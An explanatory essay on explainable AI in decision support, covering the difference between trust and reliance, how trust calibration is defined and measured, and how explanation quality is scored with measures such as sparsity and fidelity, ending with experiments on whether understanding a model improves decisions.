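# Trust calibration as a test of explainable AI in decision support

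## Explanations in decision support, and the difference between trust and reliance

Explainable AI (XAI) is the part of AI research that tries to show people why a system produced its output. Much of it serves decision support, where a system gives advice on a case and a person makes the final decision. For example, a bank's model recommends refusing a loan, and a loan officer decides whether to refuse it. The model is usually too complicated for the officer (and often for its developers) to follow step by step, so the screen also shows an explanation, meaning some information about why the system gave that advice.

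Decision-support systems are built to explain their advice in the hope that people who can see the reasons can judge the advice. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on that premise in 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) gives the example of an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a data-analysis system, some of them false alarms, and has to choose which to pursue. Testing the premise takes care, because an explanation may lead people to think better of a system, or to follow it more often, without making them better at spotting its mistakes, and an experimenter can easily mistake one of these effects for another.

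### One decision from start to finish

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had 306 people assess loan applications, using a procedure typical of the field. Each participant first reads an applicant's profile of eleven features, including the loan amount, income and whether the applicant has a credit history. Without help from the AI, the participant marks the applicant as credit worthy or not, rates their own confidence, and names the three features that mattered most to the decision. The interface then shows the AI's advice, together with whatever explanation that version offers. The participant makes a final decision by keeping or changing the first answer, and again gives a confidence rating and three features.

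Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge and, here, the AI as advisor. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them collected a first judgement in this way. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, instead showed the profile, the advice and the explanation on a single screen and recorded one decision per loan. That is probably closer to how people use such tools at work, but when a participant approves a loan that the AI also favoured, nobody can tell whether the advice changed their mind or they would have approved it anyway. The two-stage procedure records whether they changed their answer, but committing to an answer beforehand may itself change how a person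 treats the advice.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that separates the effect of an AI's advice from the effect of its explanation. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles in which they had to infer the missing panel of a pattern, and they answered three times: before any help, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Mean confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, changed little after the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The sample is too small and the task too narrow to support a general claim, and the same team found that written explanations did raise accuracy on verbal logic problems. The study gives firmer support for measuring each stage separately,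 because comparing only the first and last answers would have made the accuracy gain look like an effect of the explanation when it came entirely from the advice.

### What the user sees

Explanations come in several kinds, and the loan screen that Cau and Spano built is a convenient example. Every participant who had AI help saw the same basic panel, which showed the recommendation, the model's confidence in it, and the model's accuracy on test data. For most of them, the panel also included one kind of explanation.

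Feature weights are added as a bar chart. Each attribute of the applicant has a bar, green if it counted towards acceptance and purple if it counted towards rejection, and the bar's length shows how much it counted. The numbers come from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

A heat map does much the same for images. Cohen and colleagues used a version called occlusion sensitivity, in which software covers one patch of the image at a time, records how much the model's output changes, and colours the patch accordingly. The user sees the puzzle with the influential regions highlighted.

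Similar examples explain a prediction by analogy. The loan screen shows the three applicants in the training data who most resemble the current applicant, along with the model's prediction for each, and highlights the values that differ. It doesn't describe the model's inner workings. Cau and Spano expected that some users would skip the comparison and go with whichever prediction most of the three received, which seems a reasonable worry.

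A counterfactual explanation shows a changed version of the case that would have received the opposite decision, such as the same applicant with a smaller loan. Fernández-Loría (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, defines such an explanation as a set of inputs such that changing all of them changes the decision, but changing only some of them does not. He also argues that feature weights can mislead, because an input may weigh heavily in the model's score and still make no difference to the decision. Suppose that a bank approves everyone who scores above 0.50, and that an applicant's income raises their score from 0.70 to 0.95. Income will have a large weight, but the bank would have approved the loan without that increase.

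The last common kind is the written rationale, a few sentences of ordinary prose. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked people whether the prices in used-car advertisements were reasonable, and had a language model give a verdict and a short argument for it based on the photographs and technical specifications. A written rationale is the closest of these kinds to what a colleague might offer, and it requires no skill in reading charts.

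He et al. match each kind of explanation to the question a user might ask. Feature weights suit a user who wants to know why the model reached its verdict, and a counterfactual suits one who wants to know what would have to change for the verdict to be different. The loan officer also wants to know whether the verdict is correct, which none of these explanations shows directly. The officer has to infer it, perhaps by noticing that a long bar belongs to an attribute that should be irrelevant, or that the "similar" applicants are not very similar. The experiments have to test whether people can make such inferences.

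### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on automation. It defines trust as an attitude, specifically the user's expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help them reach their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and stand to lose something. Some earlier writers had defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, and others as the act of depending on someone.

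Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using Fishbein and Ajzen's framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance, the observable act of following a system's advice, as a behaviour. Workload and people's confidence in their own ability also affect behaviour, so a researcher who defines trust as behaviour will count the effects of these factors as trust. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Trust is still sometimes defined as willingness, as in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), but that paper also treats reliance separately, as whether people act on the advice, so the distinction holds under either definition of trust.

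Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system. It is how well the system performs the task under the conditions of use, which can differ from how well it performs on test data. Cau and Spano showed their participants the model's accuracy on test data, which was about 83%, but deliberately chose loans on which the model did worse. On the eight loans of the main session, it was right five times, or 62.5%. A participant who expected 83% accuracy in that session was being reasonable but overestimated the model's trustworthiness. Trust calibration concerns how closely a user's trust matches the system's trustworthiness.

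How much people trust a system can differ greatly from how much they rely on it. A hypothetical insurance claims handler has little trust in the fraud-detection system her employer bought, but she follows nearly all of its advice because she has only four minutes per file and needs a supervisor's signature whenever she departs from it. A hypothetical pharmacist trusts his dose-checking software but still works out every dose himself, because a mistake could kill someone. He hardly relies on the software, even though his answers almost always match its output.

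Both cases have counterparts in the literature. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who considered their instructors more credible than AI but still took their questions to the AI, which is available at any hour and does not expose them to anyone's judgement. One student, who knew that the AI makes mistakes, said "I use it way more than I probably should." Nobody forced these students to use the AI, so their case is milder than the claims handler's. For the pharmacist's case, *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) lists perceived risk and self-confidence among the reasons a person may trust a system but choose not to rely on it.

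The pharmacist's case also shows that agreement is weaker evidence of reliance than it looks. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) defines reliance as behaviour that follows *from* the advice, and the pharmacist's behaviour does not. Someone who looked only at how often his final answer matched the software's would wrongly conclude that he relied on it heavily.

Confusing trust with reliance has made some research findings appear to conflict. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments from 2019 that both set out to measure trust. Lai and Tan asked people to identify fake hotel reviews, defined trust as the share of the machine's predictions that people followed, and found that heat maps and examples increased it. Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions, measured trust with a questionnaire, and found that explanations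 made no difference. The first study measured reliance and the second measured trust, so both findings could well be true.

People's answers to a trust questionnaire are a limited guide to whether they will rely on an AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between participants' scores on a scale of trust and belief and their tendency to follow the AI's advice was 0.425, so the scores account for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. Scharowski and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, reports similar discrepancies in several studies and notes that most researchers still measure trust by self-report.

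Scharowski and colleagues report, without adopting, a more radical view that people cannot trust a machine at all and can only rely on it. On this view, trust involves the possibility of betrayal, and a machine cannot betray people because it is unaware of their vulnerability. Even if this is right, users would still have expectations about how well a system will serve them, and those expectations could be too high or too low. Researchers who stopped using the word "trust" would need another word for these expectations.

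### A hundred cases

Neither more trust nor more reliance is good in itself. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

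Suppose that a person judges 100 yes-or-no cases alone, and that an AI judges the same 100.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Human wrong | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Working alone on 100 cases, the user gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. The user then receives the AI's advice on every case and makes the final decision. Since there are only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 66 cases. In the 8 where both are wrong, the advice confirms the user's mistake, and only something odd in the explanation could raise a doubt. They disagree in the other 34, where the AI is right in 22 and the user in 12. The user can see that they disagree but not which of them is right.

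A user who never defers to the AI gets 70 answers right, and one who always defers gets 80. A user who defers in the 22 cases where only the AI is right, but not in the 12 where only the user is right, gets 92. A user who cannot tell these cases apart and defers half the time gains 11 of the 22 and keeps 6 of the 12 on average, for a total of 75. If an explanation then persuades this user to defer in every disagreement, the total rises to 80. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would call this five-point gain a success. Yet the user has become no better at telling good advice from bad, and now gets all 12 of the cases wrong that they would have got right alone.

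Something like this seems to happen outside the arithmetic. In the used-car experiment of Mishra and colleagues, which had 240 participants and an AI that was right on 75% of the cars, written rationales raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate at which they rejected wrong advice was 40.0% without rationales and 37.7% with them, a difference well within the range of chance. Decisions became somewhat more accurate overall, because right advice outnumbered wrong by three to one, and Mishra and colleagues themselves warn against reading the gain as a sign that people had learned to tell the two apart. (They collected no first judgements, so their data cannot fill in a table like the one above.)

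*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) draws a related conclusion from an earlier experiment, and suggests designing explanations specifically to help users distinguish cases where the AI is likely to succeed from those where it is likely to fail. For the hundred cases, any explanation should be judged by whether it helps the user tell the 22 from the 12.

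## What it means for trust to be calibrated

The term "calibrated" comes from measuring instruments, such as a thermometer whose readings match the temperature. In the hundred cases above, the AI is right 80 times, so a user with calibrated trust expects it to be right about 80 times in 100. But a user can expect this without knowing which 80 answers are right, and a loan officer needs to know that too in order to catch the other 20.

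### From misuse to calibration

The idea of calibrated trust is older than explainable AI. It comes from research on operators of automated machinery, who had to decide when to leave a process to the controller and when to run it by hand. Lee and See trace it to a 1987 paper by Muir on trust and the design of decision aids and a 1994 paper by Lee and Moray on how operators adapt to automation.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave names to the ways in which people use automation badly. Misuse means relying on it too much, which can lead operators to stop monitoring it properly, and disuse means neglecting it. The terms correspond closely to over-reliance and under-reliance. (They also wrote of "abuse", when designers and managers automate a job without considering the effect on the people who do it.)

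They found that disuse commonly results from false alarms, often because whoever set the alarm ignored how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks it will catch 99 of the 100 faults and raise 999 false alarms, so an operator who responds will find nothing wrong about ten times out of eleven. If she stops responding, that is disuse, even though her low trust in each alarm is well calibrated. If the fault could kill someone, she should investigate every alarm, however little she trusts it. Calibrated trust alone doesn't determine how much a person ought to rely on a system, because the consequences of each kind of mistake also matter.

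Lee and See treat trust as the attitude behind how people use a system. They define calibration as the match between a user's trust and the system's capability. They plot trust against capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and may lead to misuse, while distrust lies below it and may lead to disuse.

They add two further properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a bank tries out three loan models that are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, and an officer's trust in them is 74%, 75% and 76%, her trust matches the accuracy of the middle model but has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the model or a particular time. An officer whose trust has high functional specificity will trust a model more on salaried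 applicants than on self-employed ones, if the model is in fact better at judging them. If her trust has high temporal specificity, it will fall when a recession makes the model less accurate and recover after the bank retrains it.

Machine-learning researchers also call a model's probabilities "calibrated" when they match how often the model is right. For example, it should be right in 80% of the predictions to which it assigns 80%. This is a property of the model alone, whereas trust calibration concerns the user, who may ignore the probabilities or misread them. A user's trust can be well calibrated even when the model's probabilities are not, since a user who has learned that this model's "99%" predictions are right nine times out of ten can discount them accordingly. But *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) points out that calibrated probabilities can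 show users which of a model's predictions are more likely to be right.

### Eighty right answers

Three hypothetical users, Ana, Ben and Chloe, take advice from the AI that is right in 80 cases out of 100. Ana gives every piece of advice an 80% chance of being right. Ben gives the advice a 90% chance in 60 of the cases and a 65% chance in the other 40. The AI is right in 54 of the 60 and 26 of the 40, which matches his estimates exactly. Chloe sorts the cases in the same way, but she gives the advice a 100% chance in the 60 and a 50% chance in the 40.

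The Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade forecasts, measures how good such probabilities are. It is the average squared difference between the probability given for each case and the outcome (1 if the advice was right, 0 if it was wrong). A lower score is better. Ana's score is (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.16. For Ben, the 60 cases contribute 54 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 = 5.4 and the 40 contribute 26 × 0.1225 + 14 × 0.4225 = 9.1, so his score is 14.5 / 100 = 0.145.

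| User | Trust in the 60 cases (AI right in 54) | Trust in the 40 cases (AI right in 26) | Average trust | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.160 |
| Ben | 90% | 65% | 80% | 0.145 |
| Chloe | 100% | 50% | 80% | 0.160 |

Average trust is 80% for all three, and matches the AI's accuracy. Ben has the best Brier score, while Ana and Chloe have the same score for different reasons. A standard decomposition separates the reasons:

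Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability a user gives to a group of cases and the AI's success rate in that group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall rate of 80%. Uncertainty depends only on the AI's overall accuracy, so it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for everyone. Ana's calibration error and resolution are both zero. Ben's calibration error is also zero, but his resolution is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.015. Chloe has the same resolution as Ben because she sorted the cases as he did, but her extreme probabilities produce a calibration error of 0.015, which cancels her resolution.

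Lee and See mean something slightly different by resolution. Suppose Ben kept his two groups but trusted the AI at 81% in one and 79% in the other. His resolution in the Brier sense would still be 0.015, since that term depends on how he sorts the cases and not on the numbers he attaches to them. His resolution in Lee and See's sense would be poor, because a 25-point difference in the AI's performance would produce only a two-point difference in his trust.

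Ben's better score doesn't by itself lead to better decisions. When there are two possible answers and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it makes sense to follow advice that is more likely right than wrong. Both of Ben's figures are above one half, so he and Ana would follow the AI every time and each get 80 right. To do better, Ben would have to find cases where the advice is more likely wrong than right. His trust is more useful if he has another option, such as sending 40 cases to a colleague for a second look. He would send the 40 he doubts, which contain 14 of the AI's 20 errors. Ana would have to pick 40 at random, which would contain 8 errors on average.

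Users can also sort cases this way without an explanation. In the hundred cases, the user and the AI agree on 66, of which the AI has 58 right (88%), and disagree on 34, of which it has 22 right (65%). A user who trusted the advice more when it matched their own first answer could get a Brier score of 0.148, nearly as good as Ben's. Before crediting an explanation with improving calibration, an experimenter should therefore show that it improves on what users can achieve by comparing the advice with their own answers.

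Jacovi and Miller argue that trust in a model's correctness depends on access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than on its overall accuracy. They imagine a model that is right only half the time, no better than chance, but whose errors follow a pattern that an explanation reveals. For example, a credit-scoring model might do better on some groups of applicants than on others. The explanation doesn't make the model more accurate, but users who know the pattern can reasonably trust it in some cases.

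### Trust that is right by luck

Suppose a loan officer believes her system is right 80% of the time because she saw that figure in an advertisement for a different product. Her system is in fact right 80% of the time, so her trust matches its trustworthiness, but only by coincidence.

Jacovi and Miller consider trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it, so the officer's trust is unwarranted by their definition. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) accepts the same condition and notes that appropriate trust can be unwarranted, as in her case.

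The cause of a person's trust matters even when its level is right, because the system may change. If an update lowers the system's accuracy to 60%, the officer will still expect 80%, because its performance never influenced her expectation. A colleague who estimated 80% by comparing past advice with actual repayments has some chance of noticing the drop. An experimenter can look for a causal link between performance and trust by giving people systems of different quality and checking whether their trust differs. An explanation that raises trust equally for a good model and a bad one fails this test, even if it happens to bring users of the good model to the right level.

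Trust can be warranted even when the system's performance causes it indirectly. An officer who relies on an independent audit presumably has warranted trust if the auditor's figure came from the system's real performance. Jacovi and Miller distinguish extrinsic trust, which comes from a system's outward behaviour, from intrinsic trust, which comes from its observable reasoning. Explanations are supposed to produce intrinsic trust.

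The causal condition is not enough for calibration, however. An officer might watch the system handle five easy loans correctly and wrongly come to expect it to be right 99% of the time. Her trust would be miscalibrated even though the system's performance caused it.

A user can also seem, by luck, to know when the AI is right. If an AI is right in eight cases out of ten, a user who trusts it in six cases chosen at random has a 13% chance of avoiding both errors. With a hundred cases, the chance that random sorting would do as well as Ben is under 0.3%. Cau and Spano's main session had eight loans, which is enough to learn something about a large group of people but very little about any one person.

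### What a trust questionnaire can measure

The most common trust questionnaire has twelve statements, which a user rates from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the system". Researchers usually reverse the unfavourable ratings and average all twelve. (DARPA's programme had scales of its own.)

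In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998, published in a journal in 2000), Jian, Bisantz and colleagues derived the statements from people's judgements about words. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English helped pick out words connected with trust. Another 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, and 30 more each compared all 435 pairs of 30 of the words. Jian and colleagues then grouped similar words statistically and wrote a statement for each of twelve groups. The statement "The system is reliable" came from a group that included "reliability", "love" and "friendship".

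None of these people rated a particular system. Reviewers for George Mason University's database of such scales add that it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements during development. Jian and colleagues themselves called for validation, proposing that researchers degrade a system's performance and check whether people's ratings and their reliance on the system fall together.

They also concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, because the two sets of word ratings correlated at about −0.95. Opwis, Wintersberger and Brühlmann report a test in which 1,485 people observed trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated their trust. The results suggested two dimensions, one for trust and one for distrust, rather than a single one. If trust and distrust are separate, averaging the statements loses information. A user who finds a system reliable but is still wary of it may get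 the same middling score as a user with no strong views, even though wary trust may be the right response to an imperfect system.

Even a perfectly valid questionnaire could not show whether people's trust was calibrated if they filled it in once, after the task. Suppose that users of the 80%-accurate AI give it an average of 5.4 out of 7. Nobody can tell whether that is too high, because no score on the questionnaire corresponds to 80% accuracy. If another group sees explanations and gives the AI 5.9, the explanations seem to have raised trust, but they may have moved it closer to the AI's trustworthiness or further away. Asking for a percentage would solve that problem, but Ana, Ben and Chloe would all truthfully answer 80%, so their answers would not distinguish between them.

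A high score also does not show that someone is gullible. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

Trust can also be measured case by case. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK evaluate an AI's predictions about skin lesions, each shown with a heat map and a score for the prediction's reliability. Each participant saw one of five sets of fifteen cases, and the AI's performance differed between the sets. After each case, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. At the end, they completed a 30-item questionnaire about the system. The set a participant saw accounted for 6.4% of the variation in the case-by-case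 trust ratings but only 0.2% of the variation in the questionnaire scores, so the questionnaire was far less sensitive to what people had just experienced.

Ventura and colleagues then measured calibration as the distance between a person's judgements and benchmarks such as the AI's accuracy on the cases that person saw. For trust ratings, the set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in these distances, which they take as a sign that participants noticed differences in the AI's quality. That inference is doubtful, because several of the benchmarks differ from set to set. If every participant had rated every case at 70, the distances would still have differed between sets. And a distance between average trust and accuracy would be zero for Ana, Ben and Chloe. To find out whether people can tell right advice from wrong, a researcher has to compare their ratings of each, or their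 decisions after each, as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance do.

Ratings on the three sliders in this experiment correlated at 0.87 to 0.93. Participants may have regarded trust in a prediction and its estimated accuracy as nearly the same thing, in which case little is lost by treating trust as a probability, as the Brier calculation does. Or they may just have dragged all three sliders to roughly the same place. Lee and See classify trust as an attitude based on beliefs, so they would expect trust and estimated accuracy to differ more.

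### Two challenges from 2026

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object to making calibrated trust the general goal of decision support. They imagine a hiker at a foggy fork in the trail with a thunderstorm approaching. A decision-support tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The decision turned out badly even though the advice the hiker trusted was correct.

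Their diagnosis uses a distinction from decision theory between small-world problems, where the decision-maker can list the possible states and consequences even if some of the probabilities are unknown, and large-world problems, where nobody can. Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration suits only small worlds, because it needs a fact about whether the advice was correct, a stable standard to judge it by, and a fixed set of goals and options. An AI that changes what its users want also changes the standard by which they judge it. The hiker could also have dealt with uncertainty without deciding whether to trust the tool, by waiting for the fog to clear or turning back. Benk and Sokol would like AI to help people work out their goals and strategies before anyone asks whether to accept a recommendation.

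Existing theory can explain part of the hiker's problem. Jacovi and Miller hold that trust in an AI is always trust that it will keep to some contract, meaning a specific expectation about what it will do, and that researchers should state this contract explicitly. The hiker had good reason to trust the tool to find the shorter path but no reason to trust it to find the safer one, so anyone who trusted it to do both had miscalibrated trust in the ordinary sense. Benk and Sokol could fairly answer that someone still has to realise that shelter matters more than distance in a thunderstorm, and that calibrated trust in a route-finder doesn't help with this.

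Benk and Sokol also consider the reply that calibration only needs a better formal definition, such as the one in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They answer that the framework assumes known utilities and an optimal benchmark, so it works only once someone has settled what the decision problem is. Hullman and colleagues similarly argue that experiments without such a framework can describe how people decide but cannot rigorously judge whether they decide well. Benk and Sokol object that this excludes the settings that interest them most. They would instead judge the process by which someone decides, though they concede that this standard counts the injured hiker's choice as a success, which most people would find absurd.

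Their paper reports no experiment, and it concludes, more mildly than its title suggests, that researchers apply trust calibration beyond its proper scope but that trust still matters. That scope can vary within one job, such as lending. An approved borrower either repays or defaults, which shows fairly clearly whether the advice was right. A refused applicant has no loan to repay, so the bank may never learn whether the refusal was right. Experimenters can measure calibration where the bank cannot by using past loans with known outcomes.

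Another difficulty arises when the person who needs to trust the advice never deals with the AI directly. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people play students planning a semester's courses with a human adviser. In half of the versions, the adviser at first missed an invalid course. Sometimes the adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book, sometimes the adviser asked an AI to check, and sometimes an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it. Every participant ended up with a correct schedule.

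The adviser's mistake lowered trust in the adviser. When no AI took part, the average trust rating on a scale from 1 to 100 was 85 without a mistake and 64 with one. When the adviser called on the AI, the averages were 83 and 67. Trust in the AI was not significantly higher when it caught the mistake. The adviser also did not lose significantly less trust when the AI was involved, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

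It is hard to tell whether these participants' trust was calibrated, because they could have been trusting the adviser, the AI or the two together, and each has its own trustworthiness. Suppose the adviser misses 20% of invalid courses and the AI catches 90% of those. Then only 2% get through. A student who sees the adviser make a mistake is right to trust the adviser less, but would be underestimating the combination if they lost as much trust in the final schedule. In the experiment, a mistake by the adviser also lowered trust in the information the adviser and the AI gave together, even though the schedule was correct.

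Kim and colleagues set no error rates of this kind, and each participant saw only one interaction, so there is no benchmark for judging the trust ratings. Participants may even have had good reason not to credit the AI, since a single successful catch is weak evidence and they could not check it. Kim and colleagues suggest that people held the human adviser responsible for the outcome, but acknowledge that they inferred this from the trust ratings and did not ask about responsibility. The AI in their study was never wrong, and they recommend varying its reliability in future experiments, which would let researchers check whether trust in the AI follows its performance.

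## Sparsity, clarity and fidelity as measures of an explanation

Measuring trust requires people who have used the system, but developers can also score an explanation without asking anyone to make a decision with it. They mostly look at how short it is (sparsity), how easy it is to see (visual clarity) and how accurately it describes the model (fidelity).

Sparsity is a count of an explanation's parts, such as the bars in a chart of feature weights or the conditions in a rule. A chart with three of a loan applicant's eleven features is sparser than one with all eleven, whether or not those three affected the model's output most.

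Visual clarity has no agreed unit, and researchers often judge it by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that visual appeal has often guided the development of heat maps. One method, SmoothGrad, averages the heat maps of many noisy copies of an image to get a cleaner one. A more systematic approach is to compare the heat map with a box a person has drawn around the object. In the "pointing game", a heat map scores a hit if its most intense point falls inside the box. But the box marks what a person would look at, and the model may use something else. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heat map will highlight the water and score a miss, while one that highlights the boat will score a hit and confirm the viewer's mistaken belief that the model relies on the boat. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls this danger confirmation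 bias.

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. It is hard to measure because nobody knows exactly what a complicated model computed, so researchers construct cases where they do. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a test in which researchers labelled reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A model trained on these reviews was over 97% accurate, which it could only achieve by using these articles, so a faithful explanation would give them nearly all the weight. People sometimes treat attention scores, the weights that a neural network places on different words as it processes a text, as an explanation. In this test, the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

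### The LIME objective

A sparser explanation is usually less faithful, since a complicated model rarely depends on only three features. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes this trade-off explicit. It explains a single prediction by fitting a much simpler model to the original model's behaviour on similar inputs. The explanation is the solution to this problem:

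ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the case to explain and f is the original model. G is a family of simple models, such as linear ones, and g is a member of that family. The explanation, ξ(x), is the g that makes the sum in brackets smallest.

L measures how badly g matches f near x. LIME creates variants of x by removing parts of it at random (words from a text, or patches from an image), runs f on each variant, and adds up the squared errors:

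L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

In this formula, z is a variant in the form that f takes as input, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that shows which parts remain. The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between x and the variant and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Errors on variants very different from x therefore get little weight.

Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues limit explanations to K words by setting the penalty to zero up to that length and to infinity beyond it.

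Suppose a model gives a book review a 0.9 probability of being positive. Without the words "brilliant", "moving" and "short", the probability would be 0.2. "Brilliant" adds 0.4, "moving" adds 0.2 and "short" adds 0.1. Removing these words in every combination gives eight variants, which all have the same weight for simplicity. If g also has a constant term, an explanation with all three words fits perfectly, so L = 0. With K = 2, the best explanation drops "short" and is off by 0.05 on every variant, so L = 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. With K = 1, it keeps only "brilliant" and is off by 0.15 on four variants and 0.05 on the other four, so L = 0.10.

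The objective does not determine whether K should be one, two or three. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that K could be as large as the user can handle, but they used fixed values in their tests. They describe Ω as a measure of complexity "as opposed to interpretability".

*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016) tested LIME's fidelity on models that used at most ten features for any prediction, so the important features were known. LIME recovered over 90% of them on average. It can do worse on other models, because a linear explanation will be inaccurate if the model is far from linear even near the input being explained. And if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of image patches can explain why, since the colour is everywhere in the image. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME's explanations are themselves uncertain, which a user who sees only a bar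 chart cannot know.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) classifies evaluations by who takes part and what they do. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a computed proxy for quality, such as sparsity or the share of important features that LIME recovers.

In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, and they need not be experts. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with how much people's own explanations help others do the same task.

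Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally grounded evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that a type of explanation works. For example, a developer who shortens decision trees can reasonably cite the reduced length as an improvement if somebody has already shown that shorter trees help the people who use them. Functionally grounded evaluation may also be appropriate when a method is immature or when experimenting on people would be unethical. Doshi-Velez and Kim list the question of which proxies suit which applications as an open problem.

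### From a good score to a good decision

Developers who rely on these scores alone need an argument that a better score means better decisions. The usual argument is that people understand sparse, clear explanations and make good use of what they understand. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, complain that many projects assert that explanations should be simple and then build software to simplify them, without evidence for either. They also warn that an explanation can persuade people without increasing their understanding.

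*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested the argument in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments using a linear model, which adds up weighted features. The model used two features (floor area and the number of bathrooms) for some participants and eight for others, and only some participants could see the weights. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, in nearly every case, the same prediction, so differences in their answers came from how much of the model they saw and how complicated it was.

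In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its prediction. Those who could see the two-feature model guessed much more accurately than the others (p < 0.001), which supports the claim that people understand sparse explanations. Seeing the weights did not help when there were eight, and the participants who saw all eight guessed least accurately.

However, better understanding did not lead to better use of the model. On ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden (p = 0.5), even though following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

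The last apartment in the experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this prediction than people who could not (p = 0.003), even though their screens showed the $350,000 added per bathroom.

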